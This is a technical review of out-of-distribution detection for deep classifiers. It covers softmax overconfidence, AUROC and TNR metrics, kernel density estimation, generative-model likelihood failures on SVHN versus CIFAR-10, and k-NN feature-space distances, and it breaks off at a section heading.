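# Training-set similarity and centroid distances as uncertainty measures for out-of-distribution inputs to deep networks

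## What the scores measure and how they are judged

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A network trained to classify ten kinds of animal will label even a photograph of a house number as one of those animals, sometimes with high probability. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source, such as a class absent from training. OOD detection is the task of catching OOD inputs before anyone relies on the network's answer.

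One family of detection methods measures how close an input is to the training data instead of relying on the classifier's own confidence. The idea is older than deep learning. Work on novelty detection in the 1990s rejected inputs whose estimated probability density fell below a threshold, an approach for which *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) cites a 1994 paper by Bishop. Chemists have a similar concept, a model's applicability domain, which is the region where its predictions are reliable. They commonly define it as everything within a certain distance of the mean of the training data, according to *Assigning Confidence to Molecular Property Prediction* (Nigam, Pollice and colleagues, 2021). AI safety researchers want such a measure because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence,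 a concern that opens *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

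A classifier can be confident about inputs far from its training data. Suppose a cat-dog classifier uses two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the dog logit minus the cat logit is x₁. The probability of "dog" is then 1/(1 + e^(−x₁)), and the boundary between the classes is the line x₁ = 0. If the training cats cluster tightly around (−2, 0) and the dogs around (2, 0), a typical dog gets a confidence of 88%. An input at (10, 0), far beyond any dog in the training set, gets 99.995%. An input at (2, 100) is even further from all the data but also gets 88%, because confidence in this model depends only on distance from the boundary, and changing x₂ doesn't change that distance.

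Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that deep networks can have the same problem. Their theorem covers networks built on the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Almost any input, when multiplied by larger and larger factors, eventually enters a region and stays there. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. The proof needs the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction for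 overconfidence, does not help because the gap still grows without limit.

Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, avoid this problem. Their logits depend explicitly on distance to the training data, since each is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from every example, the logits are therefore nearly equal, and with K classes the confidence falls to about 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves away from the data.

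It is less clear how much of this applies to photographs. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to images directly. Unfamiliar images also differ from training images in content, not just in scale, as a house number differs from a cat. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker activations in a trained network, or activations in unusual combinations. Both effects usually lower the confidence, which is why softmax confidence does moderately well in tests despite the theorem.

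Pearce and colleagues then measured why softmax confidence fails. They trained a standard image network on each of five datasets, used the other four as OOD data, and divided the average shortfall from a perfect detection score of 100 by cause. Replacing the softmax score with a density estimate over the same internal activations recovered 4.2 points. They attributed this part of the shortfall to overconfident extrapolation and to legitimately low confidence on training images whose classes overlap. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to feature collapse (which they call feature overlap), in which the network maps visibly different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. No distance computed from that representation can recover this loss. The low-dimensional picture is therefore a good reason to consider distances, but the possible gain on images is smaller than it suggests.

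### The common recipe

Every score in the family comes from the same four steps: choosing a representation of the input, summarising the training data in that representation, measuring a distance or density, and setting a threshold.

The representation can be the raw input, such as the pixel values of an image. More often it is the feature vector, the list of activations that a network layer, usually the one before the output, produces for the input. A layer with 512 units turns each image into 512 numbers, the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional feature space.

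For the summary, one can keep the feature vector of every training example, or compress each class to its centroid, the mean of the feature vectors of that class's training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ f(x_i),

where f(x_i) is the feature vector of training example x_i and the sum runs over the N_c examples with label c.

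The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line length between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance but 0 apart in cosine distance, because they point the same way. The choice matters when unfamiliar inputs produce weak activations, as Pearce and colleagues observed, because cosine distance discards their overall magnitude.

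A threshold on the score determines whether an input is flagged as OOD. Raina and Schmah describe the usual practice of setting it from in-distribution validation data. For example, the threshold can be the value below which 95% of the validation scores fall, so that any new input with a higher score is flagged. This step needs no examples of OOD inputs, which is convenient because nobody can list in advance everything a deployed system will meet.

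| Score | Representation | Summary of the training data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | Raw input | A fitted probability density, often a generative model | Density at the input |
| k-NN distance | Feature vector | All training feature vectors | Distance to the k-th nearest one |
| Centroid distance | Feature vector | One centroid per class | Distance to the nearest centroid |
| Mahalanobis distance | Feature vector | Centroids, plus how much the data vary in each direction | Distance to the nearest centroid after rescaling each direction |
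| Centroid ratio | Feature vector | One centroid per class | Nearest distance divided by second-nearest |

These are the common combinations, but a density estimate can also be applied to feature vectors, as in the experiment by Pearce and colleagues. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of the wider field, lists feature-space distances alongside methods that use the final-layer outputs, methods that try to reconstruct the input and measure the error, and methods that synthesise OOD examples. It describes the feature-space methods as effective, though the best results often require specialised training of the network.

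How hard an OOD input is to detect depends on how closely it resembles the training data. Far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it, like house numbers shown to an animal classifier. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, like a dog breed missing from the training set. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, measured the statistical distance between pairs of image collections and found that their detector, which uses softmax scores, tended to do worse the more alike the two collections were. Near-OOD inputs are common in practice. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a network trained to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs that then receives chest X-rays of patients with other conditions.

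### Unfamiliar, ambiguous or wrong

People often use a single uncertainty score to answer three separate questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether it is ambiguous between known classes, and whether the prediction is wrong.

A cartoon of a dog is unfamiliar to a cat-dog classifier trained only on photographs, but it is not ambiguous, because any person would call it a dog. If the network also returns "dog", the prediction is right. A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side is ambiguous because both labels fit it equally well, even though it may come from the same source as the training data. An airplane is unfamiliar, and neither label is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may still be confident about the airplane if it happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs.

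Li and colleagues showed that the confusion makes detection less accurate. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, contains many pictures that show objects from several classes at once. These pictures are in-distribution by definition, but scores based on the classifier's output indicated much more uncertainty for them than for other in-distribution pictures. The detection score for telling them apart from pictures of unseen classes was only around 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

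Distance scores can fail when inputs from a new class lie close to the training data in feature space. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so the feature vectors of the two overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with a score of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues conclude from results like these that detecting OOD inputs with an ordinary classifier is misspecified from the start. Feature distances measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and output scores measure how uncertain the label is, but neither shows whether the input came from a different source. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but distance scores can still detect an unusual feature vector. Their value as OOD detectors then depends on whether the network's features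 separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

This division partly matches the one in the literature between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlap between classes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about the right model. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits should have aleatoric uncertainty about a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, and epistemic uncertainty about a picture of clothing. Ambiguity corresponds closely to aleatoric uncertainty, but unfamiliarity corresponds only loosely to epistemic uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. Li and colleagues observe that with unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but an airplane would still be just as far out of distribution.

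A network can misclassify even an ordinary, unambiguous photograph because it learned a poor decision boundary. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treat predicting errors and detecting OOD inputs as related problems and test them separately, although they try the same softmax score on both.

Some systems report indecision between known classes separately from unfamiliarity with the input. Jorgensen, Holodnak and colleagues (2022), in *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification*, built a classifier that labels encrypted network traffic by application type. It outputs class probabilities, which show indecision, and a distance-based score for traffic that may belong to an unknown class. When they tested it on traffic from the video-call program Zoom, a category missing from the training data, the distance score marked over 77% of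 the samples as significantly out of distribution. After they retrained the model with about two hours of labelled Zoom traffic, the share fell to 26%. New labelled examples can reduce this kind of uncertainty, but more data will not settle a sample that truly fits two known classes.

### How tests grade a score

To test a detector, researchers mix in-distribution and OOD inputs, compute a score for each, and check how well the scores separate the two groups. Suppose a higher score means more uncertainty, and ten inputs receive these scores:

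- In-distribution: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8
- OOD: 5, 6, 7, 9, 10

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Here, five inputs of each kind give 25 pairs. The OOD inputs with scores 5, 6 and 7 each score higher than four of the in-distribution inputs, and those with 9 and 10 score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 88%.

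TNR at 95% TPR (true negative rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, accepting four would give 80%, so the threshold must accept all five and cannot be below 8. Only two of the five OOD inputs, those at 9 and 10, are above 8, so the TNR is 40%.

The in-distribution input with score 8 causes the whole difference. Had it scored 4.5, both measures would be 100%. AUROC averages over all pairs, so a few such outliers barely change it, but they can greatly lower the TNR at 95% TPR. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they tested softmax confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. The AUROC was 89.88%, but the TNR at 95% TPR was only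 32.47%, meaning the detector missed about two thirds of the house numbers.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%, which is absurd for noise. The AUROC was still 90% because real digits mostly scored higher. Berger and colleagues point out that a deployed system needs a threshold, which a good ordering does not provide. Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input it could catch.

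Papers differ in which group they call positive. Lee and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, as in the definition of TNR above. Liang and colleagues do the same but report the false positive rate at 95% TPR, which is one minus the TNR, or 60% in the toy example. Raina and Schmah count OOD inputs as positive, so their false positive rate at 95% TPR is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, that is 20%. The AUROC is 88% under both conventions.

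## Density estimates in input space

A density estimate measures how densely the training data surround an input, and it needs no classifier. Like the novelty detectors of the 1990s, the method works on the raw input, such as pixels or chemical measurements, and flags low-density inputs as OOD. It works fairly well when the input consists of a few dozen informative measurements, but on photographs it can assign higher densities to OOD images than to the training images.

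### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bump, the kernel, on each training example and averages the bumps. For N training examples x₁, …, x_N with d measurements each, the estimate at a new input x is

p̂(x) = 1/(N·h^d) · Σ K((x − x_i)/h),

where K is the kernel, often a Gaussian bell curve, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps.

Suppose the training data are the three numbers 0, 1 and 10. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, the estimated density is 0.23 at 0.5, 0.13 at 10 and 0.00005 at 5. The estimate is low in the gap between 1 and 10, as it should be. It is also lower at 10 than at 0.5, whereas distance to the nearest training example would rank 10 as more familiar. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the density at 0.5 drops to 0.00001, even though 0.5 lies between two training examples. With a bandwidth of 10, the kernels overlap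 so much that the density is slightly higher at 5 than at 0.5.

No bandwidth makes kernel density estimation (KDE) work well when inputs have thousands of measurements. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, three for each pixel. If the range of each measurement is divided into ten intervals, three measurements give 1,000 cells to fill with data, and 3,072 give 10^3072. Distances also become nearly equal. If the 3,072 values were independent standard Gaussian variables (mean 0, variance 1), a new input would lie about 78 from a typical training example and about 75 from the nearest of 50,000. A bandwidth wide enough to reach the nearest example would reach most of the others too, and a narrower one would reach no examples, even for an ordinary input. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so photographs vary in fewer than 3,072 independent directions, but still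 in too many for KDE.

### Applicability domains for materials models

Models that predict the properties of materials often use only a few dozen descriptors, such as the average or maximum of an elemental property over a material's constituents. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) used KDE to define the applicability domain of such models in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*. They rescaled every descriptor to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that one bandwidth would suit them all, and chose a kernel that is exactly zero beyond the bandwidth. Their dissimilarity score is

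s(x) = 1 − p̂(x) / max p̂(a),

where the maximum runs over the training examples a. A score of 0 marks the densest part of the training data, and a score of 1 marks an input that no kernel reaches.

The researchers first checked the score against chemical knowledge by testing whether it separated materials related to the training data from unrelated ones. They graded each test by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are in the domain) and recall (the share of in-domain inputs that are accepted). F1 ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 over six tests. The score separated irradiated steels perfectly from copper and aluminium alloys. It did worst on data about impurity atoms diffusing through metals. The researchers had labelled the lanthanides in these data as outside the domain, but they scored closer to the training data than expected. Reaching 95% precision on these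 data required a threshold so strict that it accepted only 20% of the in-domain materials.

Schultz and colleagues also defined the domain by prediction error, counting an input as in-domain if the model's error was smaller than the average error of always guessing the mean. In all 20 combinations of dataset and model type, the score carried some information about which inputs were in-domain. Eighteen of the F1 values were above 0.7, but they overstate how well the score identified in-domain inputs. In seven combinations, the best threshold had a recall of 1.00 and a precision equal to the share of in-domain inputs in the data, which is the result of accepting every input.

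Irrelevant descriptors make the estimate worse. On the diffusion data, F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 descriptors than with larger sets of up to 1,000, so Schultz and colleagues recommend selecting a modest number of relevant descriptors.

KDE also gives an input the same score whichever model makes the prediction, so it cannot show that a model is unreliable in a region with plenty of data. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, distinguish measures that use only the input from measures that also use the model, such as disagreement among an ensemble of models. They consider the model-based measures more powerful for defining an applicability domain.

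### Likelihoods from generative models

For images, researchers turned to deep generative models, neural networks that learn a probability distribution over inputs. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average log-density of the training examples. An input's likelihood is the density the trained model assigns to it. Most early tests used one of three kinds of model.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict each pixel value from the ones before it. The likelihood of an image with D values is the product of the predictions:

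p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}).

Normalizing flows, such as Glow, use an invertible function f to turn an image into a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, where z should follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last part, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. For example, if f doubles every number on a line, it spreads the data over twice the length, so the density at x is twice the density at f(x).

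Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate an image x from a short hidden code z. The likelihood of x is an average over all possible codes, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, which takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where lower values mean higher likelihood. This is also roughly the number of bits per pixel value that a lossless compressor built from the model would need to store the image.

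### House numbers with higher likelihood than the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these likelihoods detect OOD images. They trained Glow on one image collection and compared the likelihoods of test images from that collection with those of images from another. They tested a model trained on CIFAR-10 with photographed house numbers from SVHN, and a model trained on FashionMNIST's small grey pictures of clothing with handwritten digits from MNIST. They also trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of faces, and on ImageNet.

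| Glow trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, the kind of images on which it had trained. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,302 bits per image, since each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The model's density is therefore about 10^994 times higher at a typical house number than at a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Histograms showed that nearly the whole SVHN collection had shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few outliers do not explain the difference in averages.

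The faces model also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than faces, and the ImageNet model gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes) than to ImageNet images. PixelCNN and a VAE had the same problem on the clothing and CIFAR-10 pairs. The effect runs in one direction only. When Glow was trained on SVHN, it correctly gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers.

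Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained models barely changed the gap, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout. Examining the two terms of Glow's likelihood separately suggested that the volume term caused the gap, since the house numbers had slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images in the Gaussian space. But the house numbers still had higher likelihoods under a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Images of a single colour had even higher likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

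*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) used a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and treated low likelihood as the sign of an OOD input. The AUROC was 11.3% for SVHN, which is worse than guessing (50%), and 60.2% for faces from CelebA. Treating high likelihood as the sign instead would raise the SVHN figure to 88.7% but lower the CelebA figure to 39.8%.

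### Competing explanations

A density model can assign higher density to OOD inputs than to training examples even when it has learned the training distribution exactly. Suppose that distribution has 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the OOD inputs come from a narrower Gaussian with the same centre and a variance of 0.25 per coordinate. The model's log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. Training examples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 from the centre and OOD inputs about 28, so the OOD inputs have the higher density, by about 0.54 bits per dimension.

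Nalisnick and colleagues explain the SVHN result in much the same way. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the shared mean and applied it to the constant-volume version of Glow. The predicted advantage of SVHN in average log-likelihood is

(12.3·α₁² + 6.5·α₂² + 14.5·α₃²) / (2σ²),

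where the three numbers measure how much more CIFAR-10 varies than SVHN in each colour channel, the α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian space. The expression cannot be negative, so the formula predicts that no choice of weights would put CIFAR-10 ahead. It also fits the one-directional effect, and it led to a successful test: moving the pixels of an image towards grey, which reduces their variance, raised its likelihood. The approximation is crude, however, and the formula does not cover flows whose volume term varies between images.

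A related explanation relies on the typical set, the region where a distribution's samples nearly always fall. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, more than 99% of samples lie at a distance of 53 to 58 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10^667 times higher than at a typical sample, but there is so little volume near the centre that samples almost never land there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images of house numbers occupy a similar region of high density and low probability. As evidence, they note that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images resembling house numbers. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on a FashionMNIST model, but the model did not generate all-black images.

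Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) explain the reversal through entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. If inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

−KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between Q and the model, and H is the entropy. A simple collection such as SVHN can have a large mismatch and still score well because its entropy is low. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood of the narrow data by 0.32 per coordinate, in natural-log units, but their lower entropy raises it by 0.69. The formula is a mathematical identity, so the open question is how large its two parts are for real images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure them, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

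Variance, typicality and entropy describe the same fact in the Gaussian example, but none of them explains what an image model has learned. Zhang and colleagues tested whether likelihoods mostly reflect local features, such as edges and smooth patches, which all photographs share. They built a restricted PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Its samples had plausible textures but depicted nothing recognisable. When both models were trained on CIFAR-10, the restricted one did worse than the full one on CIFAR-10 test images (3.25 against 3.12 bits per dimension). On SVHN both scored 2.13, and on faces they scored 3.35 and 3.33. What the full model had learned from more distant pixels therefore made almost no difference to the likelihood of OOD images. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations because it comes from changing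 the model and measuring the result.

Others blame the model's poor fit. In the Gaussian example, the narrow distribution overlaps the training distribution, so an exact model gives its samples positive density. The distributions of SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs may not overlap at all. If they don't, an exact model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of zero, and any higher density is an error in the model. For this reason, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the source of CIFAR-10 could ever produce a picture like those in SVHN, which nobody can determine from a finite sample.

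In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) identified one reason that flows and VAEs can misfit their training data. Image collections often form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, but the Gaussian prior these models usually use has a single peak. A smooth invertible function cannot split one connected region cleanly into two, so some density remains in the gap between the clusters. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, the average log-density was −3.25 for training data and −4.87 for OOD points in the gap. Replacing the Gaussian with a two-peak Gaussian mixture lowered the OOD average to −40.11.

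The two-peaked version also lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits under models trained on trousers and sneakers. But Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of the data, because full datasets would need many clusters. Single-peaked models still had the problem when trained on only trousers or only sneakers, with no second class to separate, so although the shape of the Gaussian space matters, it cannot be the whole cause.

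### Why density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that low density is an unreliable sign of an OOD input even when the model is exact. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone measures the same data on a different scale. If y = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

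Suppose a positive quantity x has density e^(−x), and an analyst decides to record its natural logarithm instead. The same points then have these densities:

| Value of x | Density in x | Density in ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.034 |

Of the three values, 5 is the most unusual on the original scale, but 0.001 is the most unusual on the logarithmic scale. No information is lost in the change of scale, because each value can be recovered from its logarithm. One can even choose coordinates in which the density is the same everywhere, so that no point looks unusual. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a rule that flags low density fails a basic requirement for a good classifier, namely that its answers should not change under an invertible change of representation. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives further examples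 of transformations that make a search for low-density events fail.

The argument shows that low density cannot define out-of-distribution inputs, but it explains the SVHN result less well. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, and relabelling a finite set of images leaves the probability of each one unchanged. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested assigns probabilities to these discrete values, and it still gave house numbers higher probability than CIFAR-10 images. People who work with images also agree on pixels as the coordinates, which a defender of density estimates could cite in reply. This agreement makes the scores reproducible, but it gives no reason why low density in pixel coordinates should correspond to unfamiliar content.

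### Repairs

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. It takes a batch of M inputs and flags the whole batch if

| −(1/M) · Σ log p(x_m) − Ĥ | > ε,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training examples. The threshold ε comes from repeatedly drawing random batches of the same size from held-out in-distribution data.

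With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Needing batches is a serious limitation, because a deployed classifier usually has to judge inputs one at a time, and its OOD inputs may come from different sources. The test also fails when two collections have similar likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on clothing images gave NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, nearly the same range of likelihoods as the clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images per batch. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute such failures to the test using the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data. A change of coordinates can also defeat the test, since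 it has nothing to compare if every point has the same density.

Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second, reference model r:

log p(x) − log r(x).

A low ratio means the input is no more likely under the model of the training data than under the reference, which suggests it is OOD. The ratio addresses two of the objections to plain likelihood. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the incoming data also cancels on average, leaving KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ P_θ), where R is the reference distribution. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference, and the methods differ mainly in that choice.

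Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a background model on randomly perturbed versions of the training images. The perturbations destroy the objects but leave general statistics, such as large smooth areas, mostly intact. For this method, Zhang and colleagues list AUROCs of 99.7% for MNIST digits against clothing and 91.2% for SVHN against CIFAR-10. They object that not every image divides neatly into background and content, and that the perturbation method has no principled basis. Relative Mahalanobis distance also subtracts a background score, but it works on feature vectors.

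Zhang and colleagues used their own restricted PixelCNN as the reference, so that the ratio cancels the local features and leaves the larger structure. This gave the best results of the ratio methods they compared. If the neighbourhood is too large, however, the restricted model approaches the full one and the ratio approaches 1 for every image. They left out pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on the grounds that these share classes, so their results give little evidence about near-OOD inputs.

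A correction for input complexity uses an ordinary image compressor in place of a trained reference model. Its score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the length in bits of the losslessly compressed image, and a higher score suggests an OOD input. Simple images have high likelihoods but also compress well, so the subtraction removes much of their advantage. The compressor FLIF needs on average 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN. Combined with the Glow likelihoods above, this gives average scores of about −0.73 for CIFAR-10 and −0.54 for SVHN, so the house numbers now look more unusual, as they should.

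The correction depends on the compressor and works poorly when the OOD images are about as complex as the training images. With PNG, which compresses less well than FLIF, the AUROC for Glow on SVHN was only 75.4%. CelebA faces compress about as well as CIFAR-10 images, and on them the FLIF correction gave only 53.5% with a PixelCNN. Zhang and colleagues got 60.2% from the uncorrected likelihood of their own PixelCNN.

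| AUROC, in % | MNIST against FashionMNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | CelebA against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN likelihood | 7.4 | 11.3 | 60.2 |
| Ratio to a background model | 99.7 | 91.2 | not reported |
| Glow with FLIF correction | 99.8 | 95.0 | 73.6 |
| PixelCNN with FLIF correction | 96.7 | 92.9 | 53.5 |
| Ratio to a local model | 100.0 | 96.9 | 94.9 |

Zhang and colleagues took the figures for the background ratio and the FLIF corrections from the original papers, so gaps of a few points may come from differences in training. Choi and colleagues reported near-perfect detection of SVHN with a score that combines the likelihoods of several models, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

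### Newer generative models

These image experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used flows, PixelCNNs and VAEs. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have since become the standard image generators and can also provide a likelihood or a bound on one. The identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem applies to any model whose density covers the whole input space, so better-looking samples do not guarantee a correct ranking. A more accurate model will rank house numbers below CIFAR-10 images only if the mismatch term for house numbers outweighs their lower entropy. Training on CIFAR-10 alone does not ensure this, because it raises the density at the training images without specifying the density elsewhere.

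Another approach restricts the model to a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all images, since real photographs occupy only a small part of that space. The identity does not apply directly to such models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point to flows of this kind that were trained on FashionMNIST and correctly gave MNIST digits lower likelihoods, although success on one pair of datasets is limited evidence. Schultz and colleagues suggest that KDE could handle images if it used a network's feature vectors instead of pixels, but they did not test this.

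## Distance to the nearest training examples

Most distance scores for images compare feature vectors instead of pixels, as Schultz and colleagues suggested for KDE. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes most of the values in a photograph but not what it shows, so pixel distance is a poor guide to content. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, argue for measuring distance at the layer before the output. Its feature vectors are much shorter than the input, which makes density easier to estimate. They also carry most of what the network has learned about the classes, because the logits are a linear function of them. A network that classifies well must therefore put images of different classes in different regions of feature space, so an input's neighbours there tend to share its class.

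### Computing the k-NN score

The k-NN distance runs from an input's feature vector to its k-th nearest training example. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use it as follows:

1. Run every training image through the trained network once and store its feature vector φ(x_i).
2. Divide each vector by its length, z_i = φ(x_i)/‖φ(x_i)‖, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1.
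3. For a new input, compute the normalised vector z and its Euclidean distance to every stored vector. The score r_k(z) is the k-th smallest distance.
4. Flag the input as OOD if r_k(z) exceeds the threshold.

The procedure needs no class labels. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so Euclidean and cosine distance rank the neighbours in the same order.

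Suppose the feature vectors have two coordinates and, after normalisation, the stored ones lie on a circle at 0°, 10°, 20° and 90°. With k = 2, an input at 15° scores 0.09, because two stored vectors are 5° away, and an input at 60° scores 0.68. An input at 88° is only 2° from the stored vector at 90°, so with k = 1 it scores 0.03, the lowest of the three. With k = 2 it scores 1.12, the highest, because the second-nearest stored vector is 68° away. The choice of k therefore determines whether one training example is enough for nearby inputs to count as familiar.

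*Catalyst* (2026) scores an input by its average distance to the k nearest neighbours, which Sun and colleagues found to work about as well as the distance to the k-th neighbour. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from the training examples' own k-th neighbour distances. Held-out images are safer for this, since a network often fits its training images more tightly than new ones from the same source.

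### The link to density

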